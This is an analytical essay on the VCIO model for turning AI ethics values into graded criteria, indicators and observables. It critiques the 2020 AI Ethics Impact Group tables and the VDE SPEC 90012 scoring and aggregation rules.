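# The VCIO model: turning AI ethics values into criteria, indicators and observables

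## What the VCIO model is and how its four levels relate

The VCIO model is a method for turning abstract ethical values, such as transparency or justice, into questions about an AI system that an assessor can answer and grade. It is named after its four levels, which are values, criteria, indicators and observables. The AI Ethics Impact Group first applied it to AI in its April 2020 report *From Principles to Practice*, which also proposed a label for AI products and a scheme for sorting uses of AI by risk. The German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung led the group, whose members included computer scientists, philosophers, engineers, social scientists and specialists in technology assessment. The group cites a 2016 paper by one of its members, Christoph Hubig, an emeritus professor of philosophy at TU Darmstadt, as the foundation of the approach. The University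 of Stuttgart, where two other members worked, also credits the model to Hubig.

By 2020 organisations had published well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines. Nearly all of them listed privacy, fairness or non-discrimination, transparency, safety and accountability, but this agreement was of little use to anyone who had to act on it. Developers did not know what to build, watchdogs had nothing to measure, and legislators could not tell which rules would protect people without needlessly hindering new products. The AI Ethics Impact Group wanted to provide a way to check AI systems against these values. Its framework describes the systems, and the group left regulators and users to decide what is acceptable.

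VDE later developed the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, dated 25 April 2022. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) set out full tables and scoring rules in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, on behalf of a consortium started by representatives of Bosch and the Digital Trust Forum. Experts joined from BASF, Siemens, SAP, the testing company TÜV Süd and universities in Karlsruhe, Tübingen and Darmstadt. The specification is for products that need, or whose makers want, an especially high level of trust. A product's description does not depend on the risk the product poses. The specification sets no minimum levels, but companies, users and governments can set their own.

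### The four levels

A value is a general ethical concern that should guide action. A criterion states what counts as fulfilling or violating that value. Assessors usually cannot observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so the model has indicators: questions whose answers serve as signs. Observables are the graded possible answers, from best to worst. One strand of the AI Ethics Impact Group's table for transparency runs like this:

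| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Transparency |
| Criterion | Disclosure of the origin of data sets |
| Indicator | Is the data's origin documented? |
| Observables | Best: comprehensive logging of all training and operating data, with version control. Middle: logging and version control through an intermediary, such as the data supplier. Worst: no logging, and no control or documentation of the data. |

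People write a VCIO table from the values down to the observables. An assessor then works upwards, starting with the observable that fits the system. That observable determines the indicator's grade, which counts towards the criterion and the value. A criterion typically needs several indicators, and one indicator can serve several criteria.

The group designed the model to define what a value means, measure how far a system fulfils it, and balance it against other values. People tend to disagree at each of these steps. Hardly anyone disputes that algorithms should not discriminate, but people argue about what discrimination is, how to check for it, and what to do when avoiding it conflicts with something else they care about. The four levels work well for measurement, but the group concedes that measurement alone cannot balance values, and that regulators or users have to rank conflicting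 values for each application.

Some indicators concern the AI system and others the process around it, because a system's effects depend on the goals and the organisation it serves as well as on its data and algorithms. A developer can build an explainable system, but the office that uses it may still explain nothing to the people the system affects. The transparency table, for instance, includes a question about whether outsiders can inspect the AI model for weaknesses and another about whether an authority exists to settle disputes over transparency.

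Each kind of requirement also compensates for a weakness in the other. System requirements are easy to verify and make products comparable, but they work poorly where people disagree about what a value implies in a given setting. Process requirements work better in those cases, but on their own they encourage what the group calls "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. They also move decisions that matter to society into internal committees that outsiders cannot observe.

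### Why no level follows from the one above

The AI Ethics Impact Group's main philosophical claim is that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. If the value is sustainability, for example, someone filling in the table might pick resource depletion as a criterion, but loss of species would be just as defensible. The choice of an indicator for depletion then depends partly on what data exist and partly on a view about which resources matter. The group says that a "normative load" runs through all four levels. Each step requires a new decision about what ought to count, and whoever makes it has to argue for it and negotiate it. Scientific and technical knowledge informs the decision but doesn't settle it.

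In the 2022 table, Hauschke and Hildebrandt kept the 2020 indicator "Is the data's origin documented?" word for word but changed the criterion above it and the observables below it. The criterion changed from disclosing the origin of data sets to documenting the data sets. The best answer now requires structured datasheets that record who collected the data, by what method, and how people handled them afterwards. A team with flawless logs and version control but no datasheets could therefore get the top grade on the 2020 table but only a middling one on the 2022 table, although neither table contains a logical error. The definition of values changed too. The group had defined values as ethical concerns, and the specification reproduces the passage with "trustworthiness" in place of "ethical".

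The AI Ethics Impact Group retells Hubig's own example, which is about a lake. The value is again sustainability, which leads to a narrower value, water quality. This has two competing criteria, because people who use the lake as a reservoir want good drinking water, while fishers want water that feeds the fish. The indicator is the level of phosphate, a nutrient that supports the algae at the bottom of the food chain. A low level suits people who drink the water but harms the fish stock.

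The two parties disagree about which end of the phosphate scale deserves the best grade, even if both accept a precise laboratory measurement. They cannot settle this by appealing to the value, because both sides are in favour of water quality. The conflict becomes visible only at the level of indicators, which is a good reason to specify the value in that much detail.

This is also easy to lose sight of. When the group later discusses how to combine grades, it uses water ratings as its model and writes that a "bad phosphate level" lowers the overall result whatever the salt level. Whether a phosphate level is bad depends on who will use the water, and here the group judges it by the needs of drinkers without recording that decision.

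### Indicator politics

The group calls this negotiation over what to count "indicator politics", a term it takes from Hubig. Böschen (2025), in *Indicator Politics*, also draws on Hubig's paper but gives the term a narrower and more critical meaning, the tactical use of indicators to win support for a one-sided description of a problem. Böschen contrasts this with "indicator work", which means selecting and arranging indicators while paying attention to the context that any selection leaves out. Nuclear power is one of Böschen's cases. Even if the emissions figure was accurate, the focus on climate allowed supporters to present the plants as climate neutral, and the risks of running them and of mining uranium were no longer considered.

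The choice of indicators can also change who counts as an expert. For decades, chemical regulators could act only after showing actual damage, using indicators such as whether a substance causes cancer or mutations. The EU then began to accept signs of possible harm, based on whether a substance persists in the environment, accumulates in organisms and is toxic. Regulators could therefore act earlier, and, as Böschen points out, the relevant expertise moved from toxicologists and physicians to environmental chemists.

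The tobacco industry's long defence shows why the observables in a VCIO table matter. There was consensus on the criterion, protecting people from health hazards, and on the indicator, whether smoking causes cancer. The industry disputed the observables, meaning what evidence would be enough, and gained about fifty years by demanding the strictest proof. The parallel is not exact, because Böschen uses "observables" for methods of testing, not for graded answers. But the case still carries a warning for VCIO tables, since public debate rarely reaches the observables, and a demanding question achieves little if an easy answer earns the top grade.

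### Indicators as necessary conditions

The AI Ethics Impact Group also argues that indicators are necessary conditions for fulfilling a criterion, so one cannot offset or replace another. If a criterion requires both A and B, a system that fails A fails the criterion, however well it does on B. The group gives the example of a developer who checks a system for harmful biases but does nothing about them, and so achieves no more than one who never checked. This argument is the basis for the group's rule that, when grades are combined, a strong indicator cannot make up for a weak one.

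The data question fits the claim quite well. Documentation is necessary for disclosure, because a company cannot disclose where its data came from if it never recorded the origin. But documentation is not sufficient, since the company could keep the records private. Other questions in the table, such as who has access to information about the data sets, have to cover the other conditions for disclosure.

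The claim that every indicator is necessary is shakier as a general rule. The group holds that people posit indicators through deliberation, so an indicator is necessary because the negotiators stipulate that they will not count the criterion as met without it. This is coherent, but it requires them to leave out everything that is merely desirable, and the group's own tables do not do so. In a note on the transparency table, the group suggests that a model already in wide and well-tested use might not need additional testing, which comes close to letting one indicator substitute for another. The footnote that rules out substitution also allows for "compensation" between indicators and for "killer" effects, in which a result beyond some agreed boundary is decisive.

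Observables form a scale, but a system either meets a necessary condition or does not, so someone also has to negotiate and set a threshold. In the example, the threshold would determine whether the middle answer, logging through a data supplier, meets the condition.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt loosened the claim with a definition in which some indicators determine whether a system fulfils a criterion, and others concern only how far it does. This position looks more defensible, but the people who write the tables must now justify which kind each indicator is.

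### Van de Poel's hierarchy of values, norms and requirements

The group also cites the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel on negotiating the levels. He had reached the same view about deduction through his work on engineering design. *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (Van de Poel, 2013) arranges design decisions in three layers: values, norms and design requirements. A norm here is any prescription for action or restriction on it. The paper uses housing for laying hens as an example. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural surroundings, translated the value of animal welfare into four main norms: hens should have enough living space, nests to lay in, litter for scratching and dust baths, and perches to rest on. A 1999 EU directive turned these norms into numerical requirements. For aviaries, it allowed at most nine hens per square metre of usable area and required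 at least one nest for every seven hens, 250 square centimetres of littered area per hen and 15 centimetres of perch per hen.

Two relations connect the levels. Moving down, designers specify each element by adding content that suits the context, and they can usually do this in more than one way. Moving up, each element exists for the sake of the one above it. For example, hens get living space for the sake of their welfare, not the other way round. The higher element gives a reason for the lower one but does not fully justify it, because the lower one is not deduced from it. The strength of the justification depends on how plausible the specification is.

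VCIO closely resembles van de Poel's model, and the differences come mostly from purpose. Van de Poel's bottom layer specifies what designers should build, so a design passes or fails, while VCIO's is a scale for describing a system. The hen example also needs no separate layer of signs because an inspector can measure floor area directly. The transparency of an AI system can't be measured that way, so VCIO needs such a layer. VCIO has no layer of norms, but researchers in Karlsruhe added something close to one in 2025, in a revision called the VPCIO model.

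Van de Poel's 2013 chapter offers more useful tests for judging a VCIO table. Each norm should be an appropriate response to its value, the norms together should be enough to do the value justice, and any design that satisfies the requirements should also satisfy the norm behind them. An earlier EU directive, from 1988, required at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and set figures for feeding trough, cage height and floor slope. These requirements all specify living space. The directive left out nests, litter and perches because requiring them would in effect have outlawed the battery cage in common use, which seemed economically undesirable. A specification can therefore contain no logical error and still be poor, for reasons an outsider can state. The last test also gives a clear result on the data question. A company with perfect but secret logs would get the best answer without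 meeting the criterion, so that row is not enough on its own.

Both schemes lack a step for conceptualising a value, which means saying what the value is in the first place. Van de Poel separates this from specifying the value. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture by van de Poel, includes the objection that the three-layer diagram has no place for conceptualisation. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, shows why the step matters in practice by describing a health app under different conceptions of privacy. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible, but if privacy is control, it needs a database and an interface through which users decide who gets which data and can change their minds.

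VCIO also has no level for defining the value, although that is one of its three tasks. The AI Ethics Impact Group instead defines values in prose next to the tables. For example, it takes transparency to mean that people can explain and interpret the system, including its model and data. Because the definitions are outside the tables, two tables headed "privacy" could be used to grade quite different things.

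### What makes a finished table authoritative

If people negotiate every level of a table, the table cannot have the authority of a proof. The AI Ethics Impact Group called its own tables work in progress, neither comprehensive nor detailed enough for direct use. It relied on a procedure to give finished tables their authority. European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC would bring industry, academia and civil society together to reach a consensus, and legislators would then give the result force by referring to it in law.

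How much authority a procedure confers depends on who takes part. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised groups or future generations, so that the parties to it accept a morally unacceptable design. This worry applies to VDE SPEC 90012, because VDE's rules for such consortiums do not require all potential stakeholders to take part, and VDE published no draft beforehand. Hauschke and Hildebrandt list seventeen experts in the project group, nine of them from BASF, Siemens and SAP. The list also includes academics and a think tank, but no consumer association, trade union or body representing people subject to automated decisions. The tables may still be good, but their authority cannot rest on those people's consent.

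Authority could also come from the quality of the reasons, which the layered form makes easier to examine. Someone who took no part in the discussions can apply van de Poel's tests to a single row. People who disagree can use the hierarchy to find out whether they disagree over what the value means, over a norm or requirement, or over a trade-off with another value, as van de Poel suggested in a lecture reported by the Delft Design for Values Institute. But van de Poel also concedes in the 2013 chapter that transparent choices are not necessarily better ones, and that the tests will often leave several reasonable specifications. Someone still has to choose among those, so it still matters who takes part.

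A VCIO grade is relative to the table used to assign it, so "Grade B for transparency" means little until the assessor says which table and version they used and who agreed on it.

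## Writing criteria, indicators and observables for each value

The 2020 report names six values, but the AI Ethics Impact Group drew up tables, all unfinished, for only three: transparency, accountability and justice. The report defines the other three, privacy, reliability and environmental sustainability, only in prose. VDE SPEC 90012 later supplied most of what was missing, with grades from A (best) to G (worst), but it also rearranged the values.

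| Value in 2020 | Treatment in 2020 | Treatment in VDE SPEC 90012 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 3 criteria, 12 indicators | 4 criteria, 12 indicators |
| Accountability | 5 criteria, 14 indicators | 3 criteria, 11 indicators |
| Justice | 5 criteria, 18 indicators | Renamed fairness: 3 criteria, 12 indicators |
| Privacy | Prose only | 3 criteria, 8 indicators |
| Reliability | Prose only | 2 criteria, 10 indicators |
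| Environmental sustainability | Prose only | One of the three fairness criteria, with 3 indicators |

The group says it chose the six values by building on a meta-analysis, which according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung drew on more than 100 guidelines. Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving*, object that the source of the values and the parameters of the meta-analysis are unclear. The objection is fair, because the group says it wanted basic requirements for preventing harm and serving public welfare but gives no rule for including one value and leaving out another. The six values omit autonomy and well-being, which Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) report finding in almost every guideline they compared in *Implementing AI ethics*, the paper that introduced the VPCIO model.

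### Transparency

The group wants people to understand how a system works in general and why it produced a particular output, with explanations suited to each audience. Its three criteria for transparency are disclosure of the origin of data sets, disclosure of the properties of the algorithm or model, and accessibility.

One indicator for the second criterion is whether anyone has tested and used the model before. The possible answers, from best to worst, are:

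1. The model is in wide use, and people have tested it in both theory and practice.
2. People know the model and have tested it in either theory or practice.
3. Some experts know the model, but nobody has tested it yet.
4. The model is new.

The first three answers are about testing and the fourth is about age, so a new model that its developer has tested thoroughly fits both the second and the fourth.

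For the indicator of who has access to information about the data sets and the model, the possible answers are everyone, all people directly affected, only intermediaries such as regulators and courts, or nobody. These answers work well as observables because an assessor can check them by requesting the information.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt split this into four questions, about access to the system, the data sets, the documentation and the list of data attributes that the system uses. For the documentation and the list, the best answer is still "everyone". For the system and the data sets, access for operators, authorities and intermediaries such as researchers is enough. The company may require a non-disclosure agreement, as long as those given access remain free to publish their conclusions. The split makes sense because a company can often publish a description of its data even when it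 should not publish the data itself.

### Accountability

Accountability here means the willingness or obligation to take responsibility, whether or not the responsible party caused the harm. Organisations should name responsible people in advance and offer redress even where nobody is clearly at fault. The five criteria are the assignment of responsibility within the organisation, technical measures, corporate or institutional liability, disclosure of who is responsible, and error tolerance.

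To check the assignment of responsibility, the group asks whether the institution operating the system has set up central or shared responsibilities. From best to worst, the answers are a clearly defined contract, an agreement documented in another form, an oral agreement, and no agreement. For liability, the group asks whether the organisation has money, insurance or another form of compensation in place. The answers are sufficient resources, resources for only typical or probable claims, or no resources. This question is one of the more useful in the three tables because it concerns what an injured person could recover.

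In another row, the question is whether the organisation keeps a comprehensive log of the design process, but the answers are about logging and version control for data, almost exactly as in the transparency table. A team with perfect data records and no record of its design decisions would get the top grade.

The specification has three criteria for accountability: processes over the life cycle, liability and human oversight. The liability criterion kept its name, but its two questions are now about whether a feedback channel can give people individual information and enforce a review of the system, and how easily people can reach it. The question about money and insurance is gone, so a company with no means of paying compensation could get the best grade for liability.

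One of the stronger rows under the oversight criterion concerns the handover of control to a human operator. For the best grade, developers must design the system so that a seamless handover is always possible, and test this across its full range of operation. The grade falls if they test only the main modes, test sporadically or do not test at all, and it is lowest if they never designed for a handover.

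### Justice, later fairness

The group defines justice as equal treatment and the fair distribution of certain goods. It chose a broader concept than "fairness", a term it associates with the outcomes of algorithms. The definition also covers click work, the manual labelling of training data, which is often done at specialised companies by workers without a minimum wage or other labour rights. The five criteria for justice are identifying and assessing trade-offs, assessing sources of bias, social justice, detecting and preventing bias, and participatory procedures.

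The only indicator for trade-offs is whether anyone has identified and assessed them. The best answer is a regular external assessment of the technology's impact, followed by a single external assessment, an internal assessment and no assessment. Another row covers external investigation of the sources of error. Its answers, in order, are investigation by an independent institution, by a trade association, by an internal department, by the development team, and no investigation. The third and fourth answers begin with "yes", although an investigation by the company's own staff is not external.

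Hauschke and Hildebrandt replaced justice with fairness and gave it three criteria: fairness during development, working and supply chain conditions, and ecological development. Although fairness is a narrower term than justice, the value now also covers the environment. Including it is defensible because the group had described environmental sustainability as a form of justice between generations, but a buyer who sees a poor fairness grade cannot tell whether the product discriminates or its developer's data centre runs on coal. Participation is no longer a separate criterion, though the best answers to several questions require developers to work with target groups and marginalised people. Martin and colleagues went back to justice because it is broader and includes human rights and equity.

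The row on labelling work is detailed. For the top grade, a company must:

- evaluate safety and worker protection;
- evaluate social security and protection from exploitation;
- evaluate the particular strains of click work, such as monotonous tasks and disturbing material;
- describe the labelling process in the data set's documentation;
- publish the fact that outside workers took part.

The grade falls as the company omits more of these steps, but it doesn't depend on what the evaluation finds. A company could discover that its labellers work in exploitative conditions, change nothing and keep its A. The group's point about developers who find biases and ignore them also applies here.

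### Privacy

The AI Ethics Impact Group is mainly concerned with informational privacy in AI. Organisations should collect personal data for specific purposes, stop processing it once they have fulfilled those purposes, and get explicit consent before using it for anything else. People should be able to correct or delete their data and restrict its processing. The group also recommends training on anonymous or pseudonymous data and building privacy standards into the processing.

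The specification's first privacy criterion has one question, whether the organisation complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The only answers are yes (A) and no (G). This question has to cover much of the 2020 definition of privacy, including the limits on the purposes data may be used for. It is also hard to answer by observation, because compliance is a legal judgement about many separate practices.

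The second criterion covers the protection of personal data in AI systems. One of its questions is how anonymous the data is, with five answers:

1. The developer can justify the claim that the data set contains no personal data.
2. The developer has removed directly identifying data and anonymised the rest.
3. The developer has anonymised the data with state-of-the-art methods.
4. The developer has used pseudonyms.
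5. The developer has taken no measures.

The order of the second and third answers is doubtful because the second doesn't specify a standard of anonymisation, so a weak method could outrank a strong one.

Privacy depends on more than the anonymity of the data set, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model or find out whether a person's record was in it. The next question is therefore whether anyone can extract personal data from the system. The best answer is an assurance, justified in a report, that nobody can. The second is a justified claim that extraction would take great effort. The third is that extraction is easy but a public report explains the risk to users, and the worst is that the developer has taken no measures. The top two answers describe how well the system protects people, whereas a developer can earn the third by being open about a system that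 doesn't protect them.

The third criterion covers consent and information. It also applies to people who never chose to use the system but whose data it collects. The best grade requires an easy way for them to review and correct that data.

### Reliability

The group defines a reliable system as one that performs as intended and has no vulnerabilities that outside attackers can exploit. It divides safety into robustness (accurate and reproducible results) and resilience (tolerance of errors). It adds the three usual aims of cybersecurity: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

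The specification's first criterion is reliability by design, and the first question under it is whether developers have defined the conditions in which the system should operate. For an A, they must publish a complete, structured description of those conditions and the intended uses, and users, auditors, regulators and all other stakeholders must understand it well. Lower grades allow a less detailed description and a smaller audience. For the lowest grade above G, developers need only describe the intended uses in a way users can understand.

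The row on attacks is much weaker because none of its answers depends on whether the developer's measures stop an attack. The question is whether the developer has measures in place to protect the system over its life cycle. The difference between B and C is whether the developer documents the measures with the product or makes the information available through "a defined interface". An A also covers measures taken during training, while at D the measures are only partly defined.

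The second criterion, reliability in operation, has a more informative row on failure. A system graded A has redundant components, a fall-back mode, an alert system, logging that survives a failure, and a way to fail securely and restore itself. At B it can't restore itself, at C it also lacks the logging, and at D it also lacks the redundancy. At E only the fall-back mode and alerts remain, at F the alerts are basic, and at G the system has none of these features. Each grade below A removes or weakens something an engineer can look for in the product, so two assessors should usually agree.

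### Environmental sustainability

The group defines environmental sustainability as an obligation to preserve the living conditions of future generations. For AI, this means efficient data centres, models that use less power, and better disposal of old hardware, which a right to repair would support. The group also wants to credit beneficial uses, such as detecting illegal fishing from satellite images.

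The specification's main energy question is whether the data centres or servers used for development run on renewable energy. An A requires at least 99% renewable energy and climate-positive data centres, which a company can achieve by offsetting carbon or reusing waste heat. A B has the same renewable energy requirement but doesn't require the data centres to be climate positive. The thresholds for C, D, E and F are 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and anything under 20% is a G.

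These grades are the clearest in the specification because each is a number that an auditor can check. They still measure only part of the value. They cover the share of renewable energy used in development, but not the total amount of energy or the energy that people consume by using the product. A second question is about publishing a report on consumption during training, and a third is about electronic waste. A wasteful model could therefore get top grades on all three. The specification has no question about a right to repair or about beneficial uses.

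### Records and results

A good set of observables answers the indicator's question, covers every case, and gives an assessor something to check. The weak rows above fail at least one of these tests. But an assessor may still learn little about the system from a row that passes all three, because most of the questions in both documents are about whether someone documented, reviewed or disclosed something.

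This is partly a sensible choice. Records are easy to inspect, and the group wanted a rating that an assessor could assign before anyone uses the system. Error rates depend on the conditions a system is used in and the people it is used on. Outsiders would also struggle to test anything without records. But no indicator in the specification sets a level of accuracy or a maximum error rate. A system could get the best grade for fairness metrics even if they all showed serious discrimination, as long as there were several of them, developed with the affected groups, in line with the chosen definition of fairness and well documented to the public.

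Martin and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a robot searches for people in an area with a radiological hazard. It has a 50% chance of detecting people of colour and a 95% chance of detecting others. The researchers judge that the system fails the criterion "Assuring fairness during development", which they took from the specification. Their verdict is surely right, but none of the seven questions under the criterion is about detection rates. The development team could have identified the marginalised groups, involved them, adopted a definition of fairness and published its metrics, and still built a robot with this gap. Developers do get a better grade for committing to validate the fairness criteria over the life cycle, which ought to reveal the gap, but no grade depends on how large the gap is.

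### A top grade that useful classifiers cannot reach

The 2020 justice table has one answer about results. The question is whether anyone has analysed the training data for potential biases, and the best answer is "Yes, demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities are ensured". This answer fits the question poorly, because equal odds is a property of a system's decisions, and nobody can establish it by analysing the training data alone.

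Demographic parity means that a system selects the same share of each group, for example by approving 30% of loan applicants in each. Equal odds means that it selects the same share of qualified people in each group (the true positive rate) and the same share of unqualified people (the false positive rate). Equal opportunity requires only the first of these, so a system that meets equal odds also meets equal opportunity.

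The trouble starts when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who are in fact qualified. The share of a group that the system selects is:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The system treats people in each group, whether qualified or unqualified, the same as their counterparts in the other group, so it satisfies equal odds.

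| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45% | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% |

The selection rates differ by 21 percentage points, so the system violates demographic parity. The developer could equalize the rates in two ways, but both would violate equal odds. It could raise the second group's rate to 45% by accepting about 36% of its unqualified members instead of 10%, or lower the first group's rate to 24% by accepting 38% of its qualified members instead of 80%.

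*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves that a system can satisfy both measures only if the base rates are equal or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. This is because, under equal odds, the gap in selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, which in this example is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

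The second option is useless in practice. In a hypothetical example by Bargh and colleagues, a bank screens mortgage applicants from two groups. In one group 33% repay on time, and in the other 10% do. One classifier satisfies both measures by selecting 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, which is no better than choosing applicants at random. So where base rates differ, only a system that cannot tell qualified people from unqualified ones can get the top grade in the 2020 table.

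The choice of fairness measure depends partly on the data. Demographic parity is easier to check than equal odds because only equal odds requires knowing who was really qualified. The record of who was qualified may be biased, for instance if it consists of past hiring decisions. Bargh and colleagues recommend examining the base rates before relying on demographic parity.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt removed the contradiction. In their table, developers commit to a definition of fairness, ideally one worked out with the affected groups, then adopt metrics that fit it and check the data against both. This is an improvement, but it also removed the only requirement that the result be fair. A future version could restore that requirement without the contradiction by grading the size of the remaining gap on the chosen measure, much as the energy row grades a percentage.

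## Turning observables into a rating for each value

The AI Ethics Label shows one letter for each value and no overall grade, so a product could have an A for privacy and a D for transparency. The AI Ethics Impact Group proposed five to seven levels, with A meaning complete or nearly complete fulfilment. It wanted enough levels to tell products apart but few enough for people to take in at a glance. In VDE SPEC 90012, each letter summarises eight to twelve answers, and the choice of rule for combining them can change the letter by several grades.

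### Minimum requirements or an average

The group compared two rules, averaging and minimum-requirements aggregation. Schools use averaging for marks, so a D in one maths test and a B in another make a C. Under minimum-requirements aggregation, one bad reading lowers the overall result, as in the group's example of water ratings.

The group recommended minimum requirements because it treats indicators as necessary conditions. It also said that all the indicators are equally important and that their effects are interrelated.

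It did not settle what the minimums should be. The people negotiating a table could assign a letter to each observable, or they could start from each letter and decide which observables a product needs to earn it. On the simplest reading, a value gets a letter only if every indicator reaches that letter, so the worst indicator determines the grade. Starting from the letters allows the minimum to differ between indicators. For example, a B for transparency might require an A for documenting the data's origin but only a C for access to the model.

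The group admits that its rule has a drawback. The maker of a product rated B gains nothing by raising a single indicator to an A, because the label stays the same. The group suggests adding a plus sign when a certain number of indicators exceed the minimum. Strong indicators still could not offset weak ones, since a B+ is below an A, but makers could earn the plus with whichever improvements were cheapest. The drawback seems smaller than the group suggests, because minimum requirements give makers a strong reason to fix their weakest indicator, which is probably where the people affected would want the effort to go.

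### The scoring rules in VDE SPEC 90012

Hauschke and Hildebrandt chose averaging, with some exceptions. The assessor starts by choosing an observable for every indicator. If a product has several parts, such as two data sets with different documentation, the worst part determines the grade for that indicator. If two indicators are alternative ways of achieving the same aim, only the better one counts. The assessor then combines the grades as follows:

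1. Leave out any indicator that does not apply to the product.
2. Check the negative anchor indicators, which represent necessary conditions. If one has a G, the whole criterion gets a G and the calculation for that criterion ends. If it has an F or better, it counts like any other indicator.
3. Check the positive anchor indicators, which represent sufficient conditions. If one has an A, the whole criterion gets an A. Otherwise it counts like any other indicator.
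4. Convert the remaining letters to penalty points, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. Average the points, round the result and convert it back to a letter. This is the criterion's grade.
5. Average and round the points for the criteria in the same way to get the value's grade. All criteria count equally, and there are no anchors at this level.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt mark only one anchor in their tables, a positive one for the question about how anonymous the data is. If the developer can justify the claim that the data set contains no personal data, the criterion for protecting personal data gets an A regardless of the other two answers. This makes sense for training data, because nobody can extract personal data that was never there, but less sense for a product that learns from non-personal data and then handles personal data in use.

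The specification's tables mark no negative anchors, so step 2 never applies. This is odd, because the question "Is the origin of the data documented?" was an obvious candidate. Hallensleben, who had led the project for VDE, used it as an example of a negative anchor in *Operationalising Trust* (2023), a presentation given fifteen months after the specification came out. The published table lists it as an ordinary indicator.

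Suppose a product gets a G on that question and an A on every other transparency question. Its grade for documenting data sets is a D, because (6 + 0) / 2 = 3. Its grade for transparency is a B, because (3 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.75, which rounds to 1. If the question were a negative anchor, the criterion would get a G, but transparency would still get a C, because (6 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2. A negative anchor therefore fixes only the criterion's grade, which is still averaged with the others to grade the value. A 2025 proposal would apply such a failure to the value as well.

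The rule on skipping also has a gap because, read literally, it would let a product with no human oversight skip all five questions about oversight. The product's accountability grade would then depend only on the other two criteria. Each of the five questions can be skipped depending on whether a person makes the final decision, can intervene in each decision, or only monitors the system, and Hauschke and Hildebrandt seem to assume that every product has one of these arrangements.

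### An unclear rule for rounding

Hauschke and Hildebrandt tell assessors to round the average "to the next integer". In their example, an A and a B average 0.5, which rounds to 1, a B. This result is consistent with both ordinary rounding, where halves go up, and always rounding up.

A product with three Bs and a C on the four transparency criteria averages 1.25. Ordinary rounding gives 1, a B, but always rounding up gives 2, a C. "Rounded average" suggests ordinary rounding, but a specification should state the rule explicitly.

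The choice of rounding rule matters most at the top of the scale. If assessors always round up, a single B among the criteria prevents a value from getting an A. With ordinary rounding, small failings may not affect the rating. For example, a developer who has only partly defined the measures against attacks gets a D on that question, which counts as 3. If the product gets an A, which counts as 0, on the other seven questions about reliability by design, the average is 3 / 8 = 0.375, which rounds to 0. The product can therefore still get an A for reliability.

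### One product under both rules

Suppose a company fails the specification's question about compliance with the GDPR but gets top grades on the other two privacy criteria.

| Privacy criterion | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| P1: processing of data (GDPR compliance) | G | 6 |
| P2: protection of personal data | A | 0 |
| P3: consent and information | A | 0 |
| **Averaging: (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2** | **C** | **2** |
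| **Minimum requirements, simplest reading** | **G** | |

The specification gives this product a C for privacy. A company that complies with the GDPR but has a D on each of the other two criteria also gets a C, because (0 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 2. A buyer who sees only the label cannot tell the lawful product from the unlawful one. A buyer who sees an A or a B can infer that the company did not fail the GDPR question, because any company that fails it gets a C or worse.

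To fix the problem, VDE would have to change the rule for combining criteria. Making GDPR compliance a negative anchor would not help, because it is the only indicator under its criterion, which is already rated G, and the specification has no anchors for values.

Averaging also gives questions different weights, depending on how many share a criterion. The GDPR question determines a third of the privacy grade. Under reliability, the criterion on design has eight questions and the one on operation has two, so the operation question about handling failures counts four times as much as the design question about protection against attacks. A product with no protection against attacks and an A on everything else gets a B for reliability.

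### What speaks for averaging

Hauschke and Hildebrandt do not explain why they average the criteria. They write only that the criteria "all have the same significance", which is a reason to weight them equally but not to let a high score on one offset a low score on another. The AI Ethics Impact Group started from nearly the same premise, that all indicators are equally important, and reached the opposite conclusion.

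There are still good arguments for averaging. It would be harsh to give a product a G because it lacks something that is merely desirable. Some questions also don't assess the product itself. The GDPR question, for example, is about the organisation, so a company might fail it because of how it handles its own staff records. Under minimum requirements, that failure would give the product a G for privacy even though the product has nothing to do with those records.

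Averaging is also less sensitive to mistakes by assessors. Suppose that a product deserves a B on all twelve transparency questions and an assessor has a 10% chance of marking each one a C by mistake, independently of the others. Under minimum requirements, a single mistake lowers the transparency grade to a C, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Under the specification's rule with ordinary rounding, the grade falls only if mistakes lower at least two of the four criteria, which has a probability of about 7%.

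Averaging does not reliably reward every improvement, which weakens the argument that it gives makers an incentive to improve. Raising one of eight indicators by one letter changes the criterion's average by only 0.125, and rounding often removes that change. Makers also have a reason to choose the easiest improvements, which may just mean publishing more documents.

Averaging also treats the steps between letters as equal, although nobody has shown that they are. Many rows do not use every letter. The row on security updates, for instance, uses only A, B, C and G, so giving customers no information is rated four points worse than giving them partial information, while B and C differ by one point.

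The best rule is probably for negotiators to identify the few failures that nothing can offset and average the other grades. Hauschke and Hildebrandt designed the specification to allow this, but they marked no negative anchors and let good grades elsewhere offset even a failed criterion. Until VDE changes that, a buyer should ask for the grades on the criteria as well as the letter on the label.

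### Who assigns the grades

The AI Ethics Impact Group addressed who should assign the grades only in a footnote, as an initial hypothesis. Makers could declare grades E to G themselves, but grades A to D would require an independent assessment. This is sensible because makers have little reason to falsely claim a low grade, though some would still be tempted to declare an E for a product that deserves a G.

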